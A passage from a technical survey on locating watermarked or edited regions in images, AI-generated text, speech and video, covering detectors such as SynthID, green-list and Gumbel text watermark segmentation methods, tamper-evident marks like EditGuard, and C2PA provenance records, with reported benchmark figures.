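In both cases the user sees a highlighted region and an unreadable message, although only the mirrored image contains the watermark. A map alone is therefore weak evidence that a particular generator made the region unless the message confirms it. An examiner could rotate or mirror the image and try again, but eight attempts at a one-in-a-thousand threshold raise the chance of a false match to almost 1%.

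Small regions make both tasks harder. On everyday photographs, these were the results for the smallest and largest marked regions, averaged over all 55 changes:

| Share of the image marked | MaskWM evidence | PixelSeal evidence | MaskWM IoU | WAM IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3% | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 40% to 85% | 9.7 | 27.4 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The decoder combines the signal from many pixels to read each bit, because the signal from a single pixel is mostly noise. In a 512 by 512 image, a 3% region has about 120 pixels for each of MaskWM's 64 bits, and a 40% region has about 1,600. PixelSeal spreads the same pixels over 256 bits, so its message is very strong evidence in a large region but almost useless in a small one. Yao and colleagues suggest that future systems hide fewer bits in smaller regions. For an altered total on an invoice, which typically fills 0.8% of the page,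 even 32 bits may be too many.

### When a later edit wipes out an earlier mark

The inpainting rows of the table show that an edit in one part of an image can destroy a watermark in another. Yao and colleagues inpainted with Stable Diffusion, which passes the whole image through an autoencoder, smoothing away the watermark along with other fine detail. MaskWM's score stayed near zero regardless of how much the edit overlapped the marked region or how far away it was. Pasting in a patch without the autoencoder step did much less damage, and restoring the original pixels outside the edit recovered the message.

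The damage was slightly worse in marked regions with many edges (a score of 0.4) than in smooth ones (1.5). This fits the finding that photographs with more detail lose more in the round trip. It is inconvenient for watermark designers, who prefer to hide a strong signal in busy texture, where people notice it less.

This weakness may be fixable. Hu and colleagues added three autoencoders to the training distortions and trained MaskMark for about five more hours, after which it recovered nearly all bits from reconstructed images. Its resistance to other changes fell slightly. The benchmark used the published networks, so its results don't cover this retrained version. A new generator may also use an autoencoder that the training didn't include.

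Until then, the watermark from the last tool to process a picture is more likely to survive than earlier ones. Suppose somebody changes the text on a road sign with one AI editor and then removes a passer-by with another. If the second editor re-encodes the picture, it may erase the first one's watermark and add its own. A check would then identify only the second tool, although the changed sign matters more.

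### Region reports in SynthID

SynthID, the watermark found in Ro Khanna's photograph, is a Google system that OpenAI and others have adopted. Several tools can check for it, but they cover different companies' watermarks. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Gemini detects only the output of Google's own tools, and OpenAI's website only that of OpenAI's. The SynthID Detector portal, which Google opened to everyone on 7 October 2026, covers Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

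It is less clear whether the portal still shows where the watermark is in a photograph. When the portal launched for testers in 2025, Google's *SynthID Detector* announcement promised that it would highlight the areas of an image most likely to carry the watermark, and the marked segments of a recording. Simons, writing at the public launch, mentions this only as something Google had said before. The launch post, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), introduces the portal as a way to find out whether AI tools created something. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page shows an example in which the portal flags a video as created or edited with Google AI.

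Gemini's reports are coarser. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a detected watermark means that Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of an image or video. For videos, Gemini lists the parts where it found the watermark, with a warning that the watermark may not run through all of each part. The help page does not describe this kind of breakdown for photographs.

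The same page warns that small edits may carry no detectable watermark and that repeated alteration can remove one. Its statement that Google's AI didn't create or edit an item if Gemini detects no watermark is therefore too strong. Google has acknowledged the problem with small edits since it began marking edits in Google Photos. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) gives the example of changing the colour of a small flower in the background, and a changed digit could be just as small.

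The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) surveyed the public detectors after a summer of launches. It had seen SynthID's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. A Reuters analysis in July found that Meta's detector failed to recognize some of the company's own images after they were cropped. OpenAI's detector can't identify images that its tools made before the company adopted watermarks.

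### Authentic photographs that carry the mark

A perfect localizer would still outline only the pixels that carry the watermark, and the editing tool decides which those are:

| What the tool does | Where the watermark is | What a perfect localizer outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the new content and pastes it into the original | In the edit | The edit |
| Pastes the new content into the original, then marks the file | Everywhere | The whole image |
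| Regenerates the whole image and marks it | Everywhere | The whole image |
| Adds no watermark | Nowhere | Nothing |

In the second and third rows, the authentic part of the photograph also carries the mark. The detector correctly reports that an AI tool produced or processed the file, but the report doesn't show whether the tool blurred a picture frame or invented a crowd. Better detection won't fix this, because the tool would have to mark only the edit, as WAM and MaskMark-ED allow. Even then, the mark would be meaningful only if the tool left the other pixels unchanged.

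If a photograph has a SynthID watermark, it is safer to conclude only that a tool using SynthID probably handled it at some point, as in Khanna's case. Simons makes the stronger claim that the watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, found that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Such a flag can be a false alarm, or it can be accurate if an assistant or an app sharpened the picture with an AI tool before it reached the person who posted it. "Made or edited" covers both fabricated scenes and retouched snapshots, so a reader needs the original file or an account of how the picture was processed to tell which it is.

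## Finding watermarked passages inside a longer text

A text watermark works through the model's choice of words. When several words would fit equally well, a secret key determines which one the model picks, and anyone with the key can later check whether the words in a document follow it. Each token gets its own score, as each pixel or audio sample does with localized watermarks for images and speech. A single token is weak evidence, as it is in unmarked text, so a search has to find a run of them.

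### The green-list test

The green-list watermark, which researchers introduced in 2023, is the easiest design to follow:

1. Before the model writes a token, software combines the secret key with the token or tokens just before it and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green share of the vocabulary is γ, often one half.
2. The software adds a small bonus δ to the model's raw score for every green token, and the model then picks as usual. If green and red tokens were equally likely at that point, a bonus of 2 raises the chance of a green one from 50% to 88%. If the model is almost certain of the next token, the bonus changes almost nothing.
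3. A detector with the key rebuilds the same lists and counts the green tokens.

Anyone writing without the key lands on green tokens at a rate of about γ. The test measures how far the count exceeds that rate:

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1−γ))

Here n is the number of tokens tested, g is how many of them are green, and γn is how many would be green on average without a watermark. If the tokens are independent, the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count, so z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γn. The p-value is the chance that unmarked text reaches a given z. It is about one in a hundred for a z of 2.3 and about one in a billion for a z of 6.

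The detector needs neither the language model nor the prompt. It also has a known baseline, because the share of green tokens in unmarked text should be close to γ whoever wrote it. The methods for unmarked text lack such a baseline, because nobody knows in advance how predictable a particular writer's prose is.

### How a long document hides a passage

Suppose a watermarked model wrote 100 tokens of a 1,000-token document, and 80% of those tokens are green, compared with half of the others (γ = 0.5). The document then has 80 + 450 = 530 green tokens, and z = (530 − 500) / 15.8 ≈ 1.9. Unmarked text has a z this high about 3% of the time, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate misses the watermark. For the 100-token passage alone, z = (80 − 50) / 5 = 6, so the same test detects it.

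The dilution gets worse as the document grows, because the surplus of 30 green tokens stays the same while the random variation increases. At 10,000 tokens, z is only 0.6. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect with a watermark they developed at Meta. A test on the whole document no longer detected a 400-token watermarked passage at the 1% level once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

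### The price of searching

Nobody knows beforehand where the watermarked passage is. A 1,000-token document has 500,500 possible intervals, and testing each one at the 1% level would flag about 5,000 on average even if the document had no watermark. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The passage with z = 6 has a p-value of about one in a billion, which becomes 0.0005 after the correction and is still convincing.

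The correction does raise the bar. Keeping false alarms to 1% of documents now requires a z of about 5.5 instead of 2.3, so a passage has to be longer before it stands out:

| Green tokens in the passage | Length needed if the location is known | Length needed if every interval of a 1,000-token document is searched |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 15 tokens | about 84 |
| 70% | about 34 | about 188 |
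| 60% | about 135 | about 754 |

A passage of the length shown reaches the threshold only about half the time, because the number of green tokens varies. With a strong watermark, the search can find a passage of three or four sentences, but with a weak one the passage must be almost two pages long.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts*, reduce the number of tests with a geometric cover. They divide the text into consecutive blocks of 32 tokens, then again into blocks of 64, 128 and so on. Even if the smallest blocks were single tokens, a text of n tokens would have fewer than 2n blocks, because each division produces at most half as many as the one before. With a minimum of 32 tokens, a 1,000-token text has 57 complete blocks. Any passage, wherever it begins, contains a block at least a quarter of its length, provided the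 cover includes blocks that short.

| Search | Tests | Best z | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 1 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Every interval | 500,500 | 6.0 | 0.0005 |
| Cover, passage inside one 128-token block | 57 | 5.3 | 0.000003 |
| Cover, passage split evenly at the boundary between the largest blocks | 57 | 3.8 | 0.005 |

The cover does better than the full search if the passage fits a block and worse if a boundary cuts through it. Its main advantage is speed. Cutting the number of tests by a factor of almost 9,000 lowers the required z only from 5.5 to about 3.6, and a badly placed block can reduce the passage's z by more than that difference.

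Zhao and colleagues tested the cover on texts of 3,000 tokens, 300 of them watermarked. On news articles with a green-list watermark, it detected the mark in 91% of texts, compared with 60% for the ordinary test on the whole document. Both had a false-positive rate of 3.4% per document. The researchers had set the threshold at one false alarm per 100,000 blocks, and a text of this length has about 180 blocks, so the document rate should have stayed below 0.2%. Repetition is a likely cause of the excess, because a recurring phrase gets the same colours every time and its tokens aren't independent evidence. Sander and colleagues count each combination of a token and its context only once. On a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, their false-positive rate never exceeded the intended one, but they checked this only for tests on whole passages, not for the search.

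Their search uses a finer set of windows, which start at 50 tokens, double in length and overlap by half. It found a 400-token passage in a 12,000-token document with a corrected p-value below 0.0001. When they split the same 400 tokens into pieces and scattered them through an 8,000-token document, the search still worked with three pieces but weakened with five, each about 80 tokens long.

A block that passes the test gives only a rough location. In one comparison, the cover's blocks had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.39 with the true passages. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second method, the Adaptive Online Locator (AOL), which smooths the token scores much as Lu and colleagues later did for unmarked text. AOL raised the IoU to 0.72 and took about two seconds per text. Testing every possible window reached 0.98 but took an hour.

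### Cutting where the p-values change

Several of the other methods come from work on the Gumbel watermark. For each candidate token, the key and the preceding tokens produce a random-looking number R between 0 and 1. The model picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the probability it gives that token. Over all possible keys, each token is still chosen with probability p, so unlike the green list, this method favours no word. The score −ln(1 − R) averages 1 in unmarked text and more in marked text, because the chosen tokens tend to have a high R.

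Li, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, apply the change-point approach, which other researchers use on unmarked text, to watermark evidence. Their method, SeedBS-NOT, takes the text and the key and returns a list of boundaries:

1. For every token, the program scores how well the surrounding window of 20 tokens fits the key.
2. It scores the same window against random keys. With 99 of them, the p-value is 1 plus the number of random keys that fit at least as well, divided by 100. In unmarked text these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in marked text they gather near 0.
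3. It lays out intervals of many lengths, known as seeded intervals. In an interval of m tokens, it looks for the cut τ that maximizes S(τ) = τ(m − τ)/m^(3/2) × max |F_left(t) − F_right(t)|. F(t) is the share of p-values up to t on one side of the cut, and the maximum is over all values of t.
4. It repeats the calculation on randomly rearranged p-values to see whether the cut is significant. Neighbouring windows overlap, so it rearranges them in blocks of 20 and not one at a time.
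5. It takes the narrowest interval with a significant cut, records the boundary, discards every interval that contains it and repeats. This "narrowest-over-threshold" rule, which also appears in the method for unmarked text, gives SeedBS-NOT the second half of its name.

Li and colleagues prove that, in a text of m tokens with one boundary between watermarked and unwatermarked passages, the error in locating the boundary grows no faster than √(mB log(m/B)) / D. B is the window size, and D, which is at most 1, measures how much the p-values differ between the two sides. Even with D = 1 and a window of 20, the expression is about 179 tokens for a 500-token text, before an unknown constant, so the guarantee is of little use for a short essay. For 50,000 tokens it is about 2,800, or under 6% of the text.

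In its developers' tests on 500-token texts, the method placed boundaries more accurately with the Gumbel watermark than with a rival scheme, inverse transform sampling. In one text watermarked throughout with the rival scheme, it reported a boundary at token 157 because the signal happened to be weak there. A reported boundary can therefore reflect a weak signal rather than a change of author.

### Watermarked stretches as temporary departures

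SeedBS-NOT treats the start and end of a passage as two unrelated boundaries. In *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar (2025) instead use the fact that the scores return to the same baseline after the passage ends. Statisticians call a temporary departure from a baseline an epidemic change, after outbreaks that come and go.

The WISER method takes the token scores and the baseline μ₀ and returns a list of intervals. For a single passage, it chooses the interval whose removal makes the rest look most like unmarked text. It does this by minimizing the sum of X − μ₀ − b over all tokens outside the interval, where X is a token's score and b is a small buffer.

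In the 1,000-token example, let X be 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, with μ₀ = 0.5 and b = 0.1. Each unmarked token that remains after a passage is removed adds −0.1 to the sum on average, and each marked one adds +0.2. Removing exactly the 100 marked tokens leaves an expected sum of −90. Removing 20 tokens too many gives −88, removing 20 too few gives −86, and removing nothing gives −70. Removing too many or too few tokens raises the expected sum, so the minimum falls near the true passage.

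A document with an unknown number of passages requires some preparation:

1. The program cuts the text into blocks of about √n tokens, such as 50 blocks of 50 for 2,500 tokens. It keeps the blocks that score higher than the best block in an unmarked text normally would.
2. It joins neighbouring blocks and drops runs that are too short to be credible.
3. It extends the remaining regions on both sides, in case a passage continues into a block it dropped.
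4. It measures how far the average score in these regions exceeds the baseline, and sets b to a fraction of that, usually between 0.1 and 0.5.
5. It applies the single-passage rule in each region, trying only start and end points near the region's edges.

WISER's running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. Bonnerjee and colleagues prove that, for long texts, WISER is very likely to find the right number of passages, and that the number of misplaced tokens doesn't grow with the length of the document. The proof assumes that every watermarked token has an expected score clearly above the baseline, and that the passages and the gaps between them are somewhat longer than √n tokens, where n is the number of tokens in the document. In their simulations with three passages, the chance of finding all three separately rose sharply from 0 to 1 as the gaps reached about √n, or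 100 tokens in a document of 10,000. If an author wrote one sentence between two pasted paragraphs, WISER would probably report them as a single passage.

The researchers compared four methods on texts of 2,500 tokens, each with five passages that carried the Gumbel watermark. These are the ranges of average scores over six language models:

| Method | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
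| WISER | 0.94–0.97 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Aligator, the smoother inside AOL | 0.65–0.87 | 0.15–0.54 | 0.91–0.98 |
| WaterSeeker | 0.47–0.52 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.56–0.79 |
| SeedBS-NOT | 0.38–0.46 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.85–0.93 |

Precision and recall seem to be calculated per passage here, since such a low per-token precision would be hard to reconcile with Aligator's IoU. Aligator probably reports many short passages that aren't watermarked. WISER's lead is large, but its developers ran the comparison, and the watermarked passages were unedited model output.

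### Giving improbable words more weight

All these methods depend on the quality of the token scores. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (Li, Liu and Li, November 2025) keeps the SeedBS-NOT procedure but changes the score. With the Gumbel watermark, −ln R averages 1 for an unmarked token and p for a marked one, where p is the token's probability. The two averages are hard to tell apart when p is 0.9 (1 and 0.9) and easier when p is 0.1 (1 and 0.1). The most powerful test for distinguishing marked from unmarked tokens multiplies each token's ln R by (1 − p)/p, which is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 9 when p is 0.1.

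The detector has to estimate p with a language model, without access to the prompt. Li and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the text before each window serves as a prompt, so only the estimates at the opening of the document are worse. They also average each estimate with a fixed value so that a few tiny probabilities can't dominate the score. On texts by two open models, the weighted score located boundaries more accurately than the original score in every setting that had a boundary, and starting from an empty prompt worked about as well as starting from a carefully estimated one.

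The same reasoning fails for inverse transform sampling, where a single altered token makes the likelihood of the whole text under the watermark zero. The researchers therefore had to build a test that assumes some tokens have changed.

### Edited and predictable text

People usually edit a model's text before they use it. Changing one word damages more than one score, because the key also depends on the preceding tokens. If the context is three tokens long and an editor replaces 20% of the tokens at random, only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the scores survive. With a fixed green list, 80% survive, but the list lacks the protection of one that changes with context.

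Paraphrasing does much more damage. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, after GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the marked passages, AOL's average IoU fell from between 0.57 and 0.86 to 0.03 for the standard green list, 0.22 for a fixed one and 0.09 for the Gumbel watermark. Zhao and colleagues call the results under attack satisfactory, which is hard to accept for paraphrases.

*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much a detector can recover when edits leave only scattered watermarked tokens. It considers a text of n tokens in which a share of about n^(−s) still carries the watermark, the most likely next token has a probability of about 1 − n^(−q), and the number of unlikely alternatives grows like n^α. With the Gumbel watermark, a detector can tell that some of the watermark survives if s + q < 1 and 2s + q − α < 1.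 Locating some of the watermarked tokens with few false positives requires s + q < 1 and s < α.

For 10,000 tokens, s = 0.5, q = 0.2 and α = 0.4 correspond to roughly 100 surviving watermarked tokens, a most likely token with a probability of 84% and about 40 alternatives. With these values, a detector could establish that a watermark is present but not locate it. Labelling every token correctly is impossible under any of these conditions. These results apply to very long texts and to methods that judge each token by its own score. An intact watermarked paragraph is easier to find because evidence from neighbouring tokens can be combined. Blanchet and colleagues' method, SPOT, marks only tokens with extreme scores. It had a higher IoU than AOL and WISER after random substitutions, insertions and deletions.

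Some text carries little of the watermark even before anyone edits it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "2 + 2 =", where the model has no real choice about what comes next, so the watermark cannot influence it. Factual passages and code contain many such places. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a draft, the mark can exist only in the few words it changes. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so the whole text carries the mark even though the ideas are someone else's.

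### Keys and the detectors in use

A search can find only watermarks made with the key it uses, so it can't distinguish text from another company's model from human text. Checking several companies' keys requires more tests and a stricter threshold. Outsiders can't run the search without a key or access to a service that holds one.

Anthropic marks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text, which Google uses for Gemini. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes detection as a private preview for regulators, fact-checkers, educational organizations and some others. The company says its key can only be used to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of the text. It does not describe a way to identify which passages Claude wrote, and it warns that the mark may be undetectable when Claude's text is mixed into other writing. *Watermarks Without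 Verification* (2026) adds that nobody outside the company can inspect its configuration, so results from open models may not carry over to Claude.

OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU on 5 October 2026. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), the proposed detector for its watermark, textGrain, adds up the token scores and returns one total for the whole text. It is unclear whether Google's public SynthID Detector still highlights the marked parts of texts or images.

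Any of these companies could in principle offer localization, since their detectors start from scores for single tokens. Detection would still be less reliable on shorter passages. *TextSeal2* (2026) reports that the original TextSeal watermark was detected in 81% of complete 200-token answers in one configuration and 71% in another, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and without any search.

TextSeal is the clearest example of a watermark released with localization built in. Meta has published the code, though *TextSeal2* lists it as released, separately from the watermarks that run in Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Once the corrected test finds the watermark in a document, the program drops the correction and highlights every token whose smoothed score exceeds a threshold. The false-positive guarantee therefore covers the finding that the document is watermarked, but not each highlighted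 sentence.

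## Checking a file against a protected or recorded original

Watermarks in AI output can't reveal edits made with tools that don't add them. A photographer or publisher can instead prepare the authentic item before anyone edits it, by hiding a signal in it, attaching a signed record or keeping a copy. A later edit then shows up as damage to the signal or as a difference from the record or copy. This works whichever tool made the edit, but it doesn't show that the tool used AI.

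### What a mark must survive and where it must break

A mark that broke whenever a pixel changed would flag every photograph that had passed through a messaging app. A tamper-evident watermark therefore has to survive compression and noise, but break where somebody has changed the content. Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *EditGuard* (2024), found this combination in networks that hide one picture inside another. Replacing part of the outer picture damages the hidden one, and the damage appears in almost exactly the same place. Their system uses this in five steps:

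1. A network hides a plain, single-colour image in the photograph.
2. A second network adds a copyright code, spread over the whole picture so that it survives local edits.
3. The owner publishes the result, and somebody may edit or recompress it.
4. A program extracts the hidden image and marks the places where it is no longer the plain colour.
5. Another program reads the copyright code.

If M is 1 in the edited region and 0 elsewhere, the received picture is D(marked · (1 − M) + T(marked) · M), where T is the edit and D is ordinary damage such as compression. The program has to recover M despite D. The networks learn only to hide random pictures and codes and recover them after compression and noise. They never train on edited images, so the method isn't tied to any particular AI editor.

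The two marks together allow three conclusions:

| Copyright code | Hidden image | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't match | Any | The system never marked this picture, or somebody altered it too heavily to tell |
| Matches | Damaged in places | Somebody edited the damaged places |
| Matches | Intact | Nobody has edited the picture since it was marked |

The paper calls a picture in the last row trustworthy, but the check only detects changes made after marking, so a fabricated picture would also pass if somebody marked it after making it.

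On four collections of conventional edits, EditGuard had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.99 and recovered over 99.8% of the copyright bits. The best trace-based localizer on each collection had an F1 score between 0.47 and 0.92. However, those localizers work on any file, while EditGuard works only if its marks were embedded in the original.

*OmniGuard* (2024) also combines a localization mark with a robust copyright code. A trained network predicts the edited area from both the suspicious image and a map of the damage to the localization mark, so the system uses traces of editing as well as the mark.

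### When processing destroys the mark everywhere

A fragile mark is easy to remove on purpose. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RecoverMark*, tested marked portraits in which an AI editor had altered the face. They also processed the pictures in ways that an attacker might use to erase the watermark. These are the F1 scores for faces altered with Stable Diffusion inpainting:

| Processing | EditGuard | OmniGuard | RecoverMark |
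|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Noise | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Removal of patches | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Low-pass filter, which removes fine detail | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Regeneration by a generative model | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.72 |

EditGuard scored 0.176 after both the filter and regeneration. A program that marked the entire picture would score the same if the edits covered about 10% of it, so EditGuard had probably lost the hidden image across the whole picture. An ordinary AI edit that re-encodes all of it could have a similar effect.

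RecoverMark avoids fragile marks. It assumes that an attacker who changes a face has to leave the background looking the same, and hides a copy of the face there:

1. Software separates the face from the background.
2. One network compresses the face into a code, and another hides the code in the background.
3. When somebody checks the picture, an extraction network reads the code from the background and a decoder rebuilds the face.
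4. The program compares the rebuilt face with the visible one and marks the pixels that differ by more than a threshold.

The mark is supposed to survive the edit, and a mismatch between the two faces reveals the change. For half of the second training stage, the networks trained only on regenerated images. When training introduced regeneration later, the system didn't learn to withstand it.

RecoverMark's advantage depends on the edit and the processing. For inpainted faces, it did worse than EditGuard after compression or noise, and worse than OmniGuard after patch removal. For faces edited with InstructPix2Pix, it clearly beat both systems after every kind of processing except patch removal, when it scored about the same as OmniGuard. The comparisons cover only manipulated faces, so they don't measure how often RecoverMark would mark an untouched face as edited.

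The rebuilt face is also rough, with a typical error of about 8% of the brightness range after regeneration, so a subtle change of expression could be hard to tell from reconstruction error. Close-up portraits are the hardest case, because quality falls noticeably once the face fills more than 60% of the picture and leaves too little background to store it in.

### Speech and video

In speech, the mark should survive an online call but break if someone changes the words or the speaker's voice. Liu and Cernak (2026), in *StreamMark*, trained a 16-bit watermark to do both by minimizing

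L = 0.01 · L_quality + 0.01 · L_realism + L_ordinary − L_malicious

The first two terms keep the watermark hard to hear. L_ordinary is the error in the recovered message after harmless processing such as noise or resampling. L_malicious is the error after a pitch shift, which stands in for a voice clone. This term has a minus sign, so training pushes the networks to lose the message after a pitch shift.

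The system recovered over 99% of the message bits after Opus compression, which internet calls use, and 87% after very heavy MP3 compression. Accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, after voice conversion (49.8%), synthetic speech from VALL-E-X (51.0%) and editing with VoiceCraft (51.8%). It stayed at 98% or higher after effects that changed the acoustic character but not the voice or words, such as a telephone effect.

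The VoiceCraft result doesn't show that StreamMark detects a changed word. VoiceCraft passes the whole recording through a neural codec, which alone could have destroyed the message, and the test doesn't include a recording passed through the codec with its words unchanged. StreamMark also averages its evidence over time, which let it recover nearly every bit with 70% of a recording cut away, so the message would probably still be readable after someone pasted a single new word into the marked original. StreamMark doesn't report where a change occurred either, so a broken message shows only that something happened to the recording.

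Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAVA*, locate edits in video by marking the picture with WAM and the sound with AudioSeal, the localized watermarks that other systems put in AI output. Here the genuine video carries them, and a gap in either one suggests a replacement. When somebody checks a video, LAVA works in four steps:

1. It compares the lengths of the sound and picture tracks and undoes any stretching of the sound.
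2. It averages the picture's tampering scores over the whole video. If the average exceeds 0.1, it assumes that compression has destroyed the picture's watermark and ignores the picture.
3. It shifts the sound by up to a second in either direction to line it up with the picture.
4. It combines the two sets of scores, giving less weight to one that fluctuates, and converts the result to a probability for each frame.

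On LAV-DF, a dataset of videos with altered faces and voices, the intervals that LAVA marked had an average IoU of 0.95 with the true ones, and 0.98 after video compression. These scores are an upper limit, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the shift in step 3.

After JPEG compression, the picture's watermark was almost useless for finding altered frames, while the sound alone ranked them nearly perfectly. Locating the altered area within a frame was much less robust. In a small test on five groups of videos, the overlap between the marked and altered areas (IoU) fell from 0.96 to 0.13 after JPEG compression, because the map still covered nearly all of the altered area but also marked a lot of genuine picture.

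Step 2 can miss an edit that runs through the whole video. If someone swaps a face that fills 15% of the frame throughout, the average score rises to about 0.15 and LAVA treats the change as compression. If the sound is original, LAVA has no other way to detect the swap. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can fail when most frames are altered.

### Signed records

A publisher can also attach a provenance record without changing the content. The main standard for this is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its records are called manifests. The signing software computes a short code, or hash, from the file's bytes and includes it in the signed manifest. Anyone can later recompute the hash, which will differ if even one byte has changed. This link between the manifest and the file is called a hard binding.

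The hash doesn't show where a change was made. A photograph fails the check in the same way whether a website recompressed it or someone replaced a face in it. For the file to show the location, the editing software has to record it. Under the C2PA specification, an entry for an editing action can list the regions it changed, such as a rectangle in a picture or an interval in a recording, but the list is optional. Without it, a reader has to assume that the edit could have affected anything in the file. Even a complete list is only as reliable as the software that signed it, and someone who wants to deceive can use a tool that writes no record.

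A screenshot or a platform's upload process can also easily remove a manifest. C2PA therefore allows soft bindings, which help someone find the manifest for a copy that has lost it. A soft binding can be a watermark containing an identifier for the manifest, or a fingerprint computed from the content and matched against a registry. The standard doesn't allow a soft binding to replace a hard one.

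Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, published the largest comparison of the two approaches in October. They work for a company that makes provenance software, but it developed none of the methods they tested. They marked images, sound and video, altered the copies in dozens of ways and counted how often each method succeeded. These are the results for one watermark and one fingerprint per medium:

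| Medium | Watermark | Fingerprint | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (TrustMark, DINOv2) | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio (AudioSeal, Chromaprint) | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video (Video Seal, ISCC) | 92% | 62% | 92% |

The video watermark's test was easier to pass because the researchers compared the watermark only with the key they expected. For images, neither method worked after large crops, screenshots or rotations of 15 degrees or more.

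The order in which a publisher watermarks and fingerprints a file also matters. Adding the TrustMark watermark changed the ISCC code, an image fingerprint, so that 62% of the marked images no longer matched their unmarked originals. The registry should therefore hold the fingerprint of the published version.

### False matches

A lookup that returns the wrong record attaches one item's history to another. TrustMark's detector reported a watermark on 5.9% to 15.3% of 85 unmarked images, depending on the version. An image counted if the detector reported a watermark in any of four forms of it (untouched, compressed, shrunk or cropped). TrustMark uses an error-correcting code, which repairs a few wrong bits by finding the nearest valid message. Random bits are sometimes close enough to a valid message that the detector changes them into it.

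None of the 85 images produced a false match when the test instead required at least 74 of the 100 bits to match the expected message. Checking the decoded key against a registry should also remove most false alarms. The key has 61 bits, so if false keys are spread evenly, the chance that one matches any of ten million registered items is about four in a trillion. The risk of a false alarm is greatest in a tool that reports "watermark found" without looking up the key.

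Fingerprints produce more false matches as the registry grows, because each file is compared with more entries. The threshold for the image fingerprint in the table allowed one false match per ten million comparisons. With the benchmark's roughly 99,000 images, that means about one false match for every hundred unregistered pictures. With ten million registered images, it would mean an average of one for every unregistered picture.

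Someone can also cause a false match deliberately. In one experiment, adjusting unrelated images by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels made 97% to 100% of them match a chosen target under the two strongest image fingerprints. The simpler PDQ fingerprint was much harder to fool. Even adjustments of up to 16 levels succeeded only 6% of the time.

### Locating an edit against the original

Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested partial edits. They altered a region covering 1%, 3%, 10% or 25% of each of 500 original product photographs. The edits included pasting in content from another photograph, copying within the image, inpainting, recolouring and adding a label with new text. They then compressed, shrank or cropped some of the images, for a total of 6,000 edited images.

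Before anyone can compare a file with its original, they have to find the original. SSCD, a fingerprint designed to find copies, ranked the right original first for 97.9% of the edited images, compared with 93.4% for DINOv2, 74.6% for PDQ and 50.2% for ISCC. A registry also needs a minimum score for accepting a match. At a threshold that falsely matched 1% of unregistered pictures, SSCD matched 99% of the images with a 1% edit to their originals, but only 33% of those with a 25% edit.

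A lookup is therefore most likely to return the original's record when the edit is small. The record is real and its signature is valid, but it describes the unedited picture. If a website showed the photographer's name and the date beside the altered copy, readers could reasonably think the signature covered that copy. Kazempourradi and colleagues say that a match should be used only to find a candidate record, never as evidence that the content is authentic.

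With the original in hand, software can line up the two pictures by matching distinctive points and then map the differences. The researchers tried six kinds of map. For each, they chose a threshold that marked 1% of the pixels in *unedited* originals after the same compression, shrinking or cropping. These are the results with the SIFT method of alignment:

| What the map compares | F1 at the fixed threshold | Ranking of edited pixels (AUC) |
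|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, slightly blurred | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Local brightness, contrast and structure (SSIM) | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Features chosen to reflect human judgements of similarity (LPIPS) | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Features from DINOv2 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| PDQ fingerprints of 64 tiles | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| The five maps above, combined | 0.65 | 0.97 |

The simplest comparison had the best F1 score. New text was the easiest edit to locate (0.93) and AI inpainting the hardest (0.56), partly because filling in a plain background changes few pixels. The fixed threshold also limits the scores for small edits. If an edit covers 1% of the image and a program marks all of it plus 1% of the genuine pixels, the F1 is only 0.67. For an edit covering 25% of the image, the same error rate gives an F1 of 0.99.

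The researchers calculated these scores assuming that the user had already found the right original. When they counted a failed search as a failed localization, the best F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.73 with SSCD and to 0.35 with ISCC. These searches did not require a minimum score for a match.

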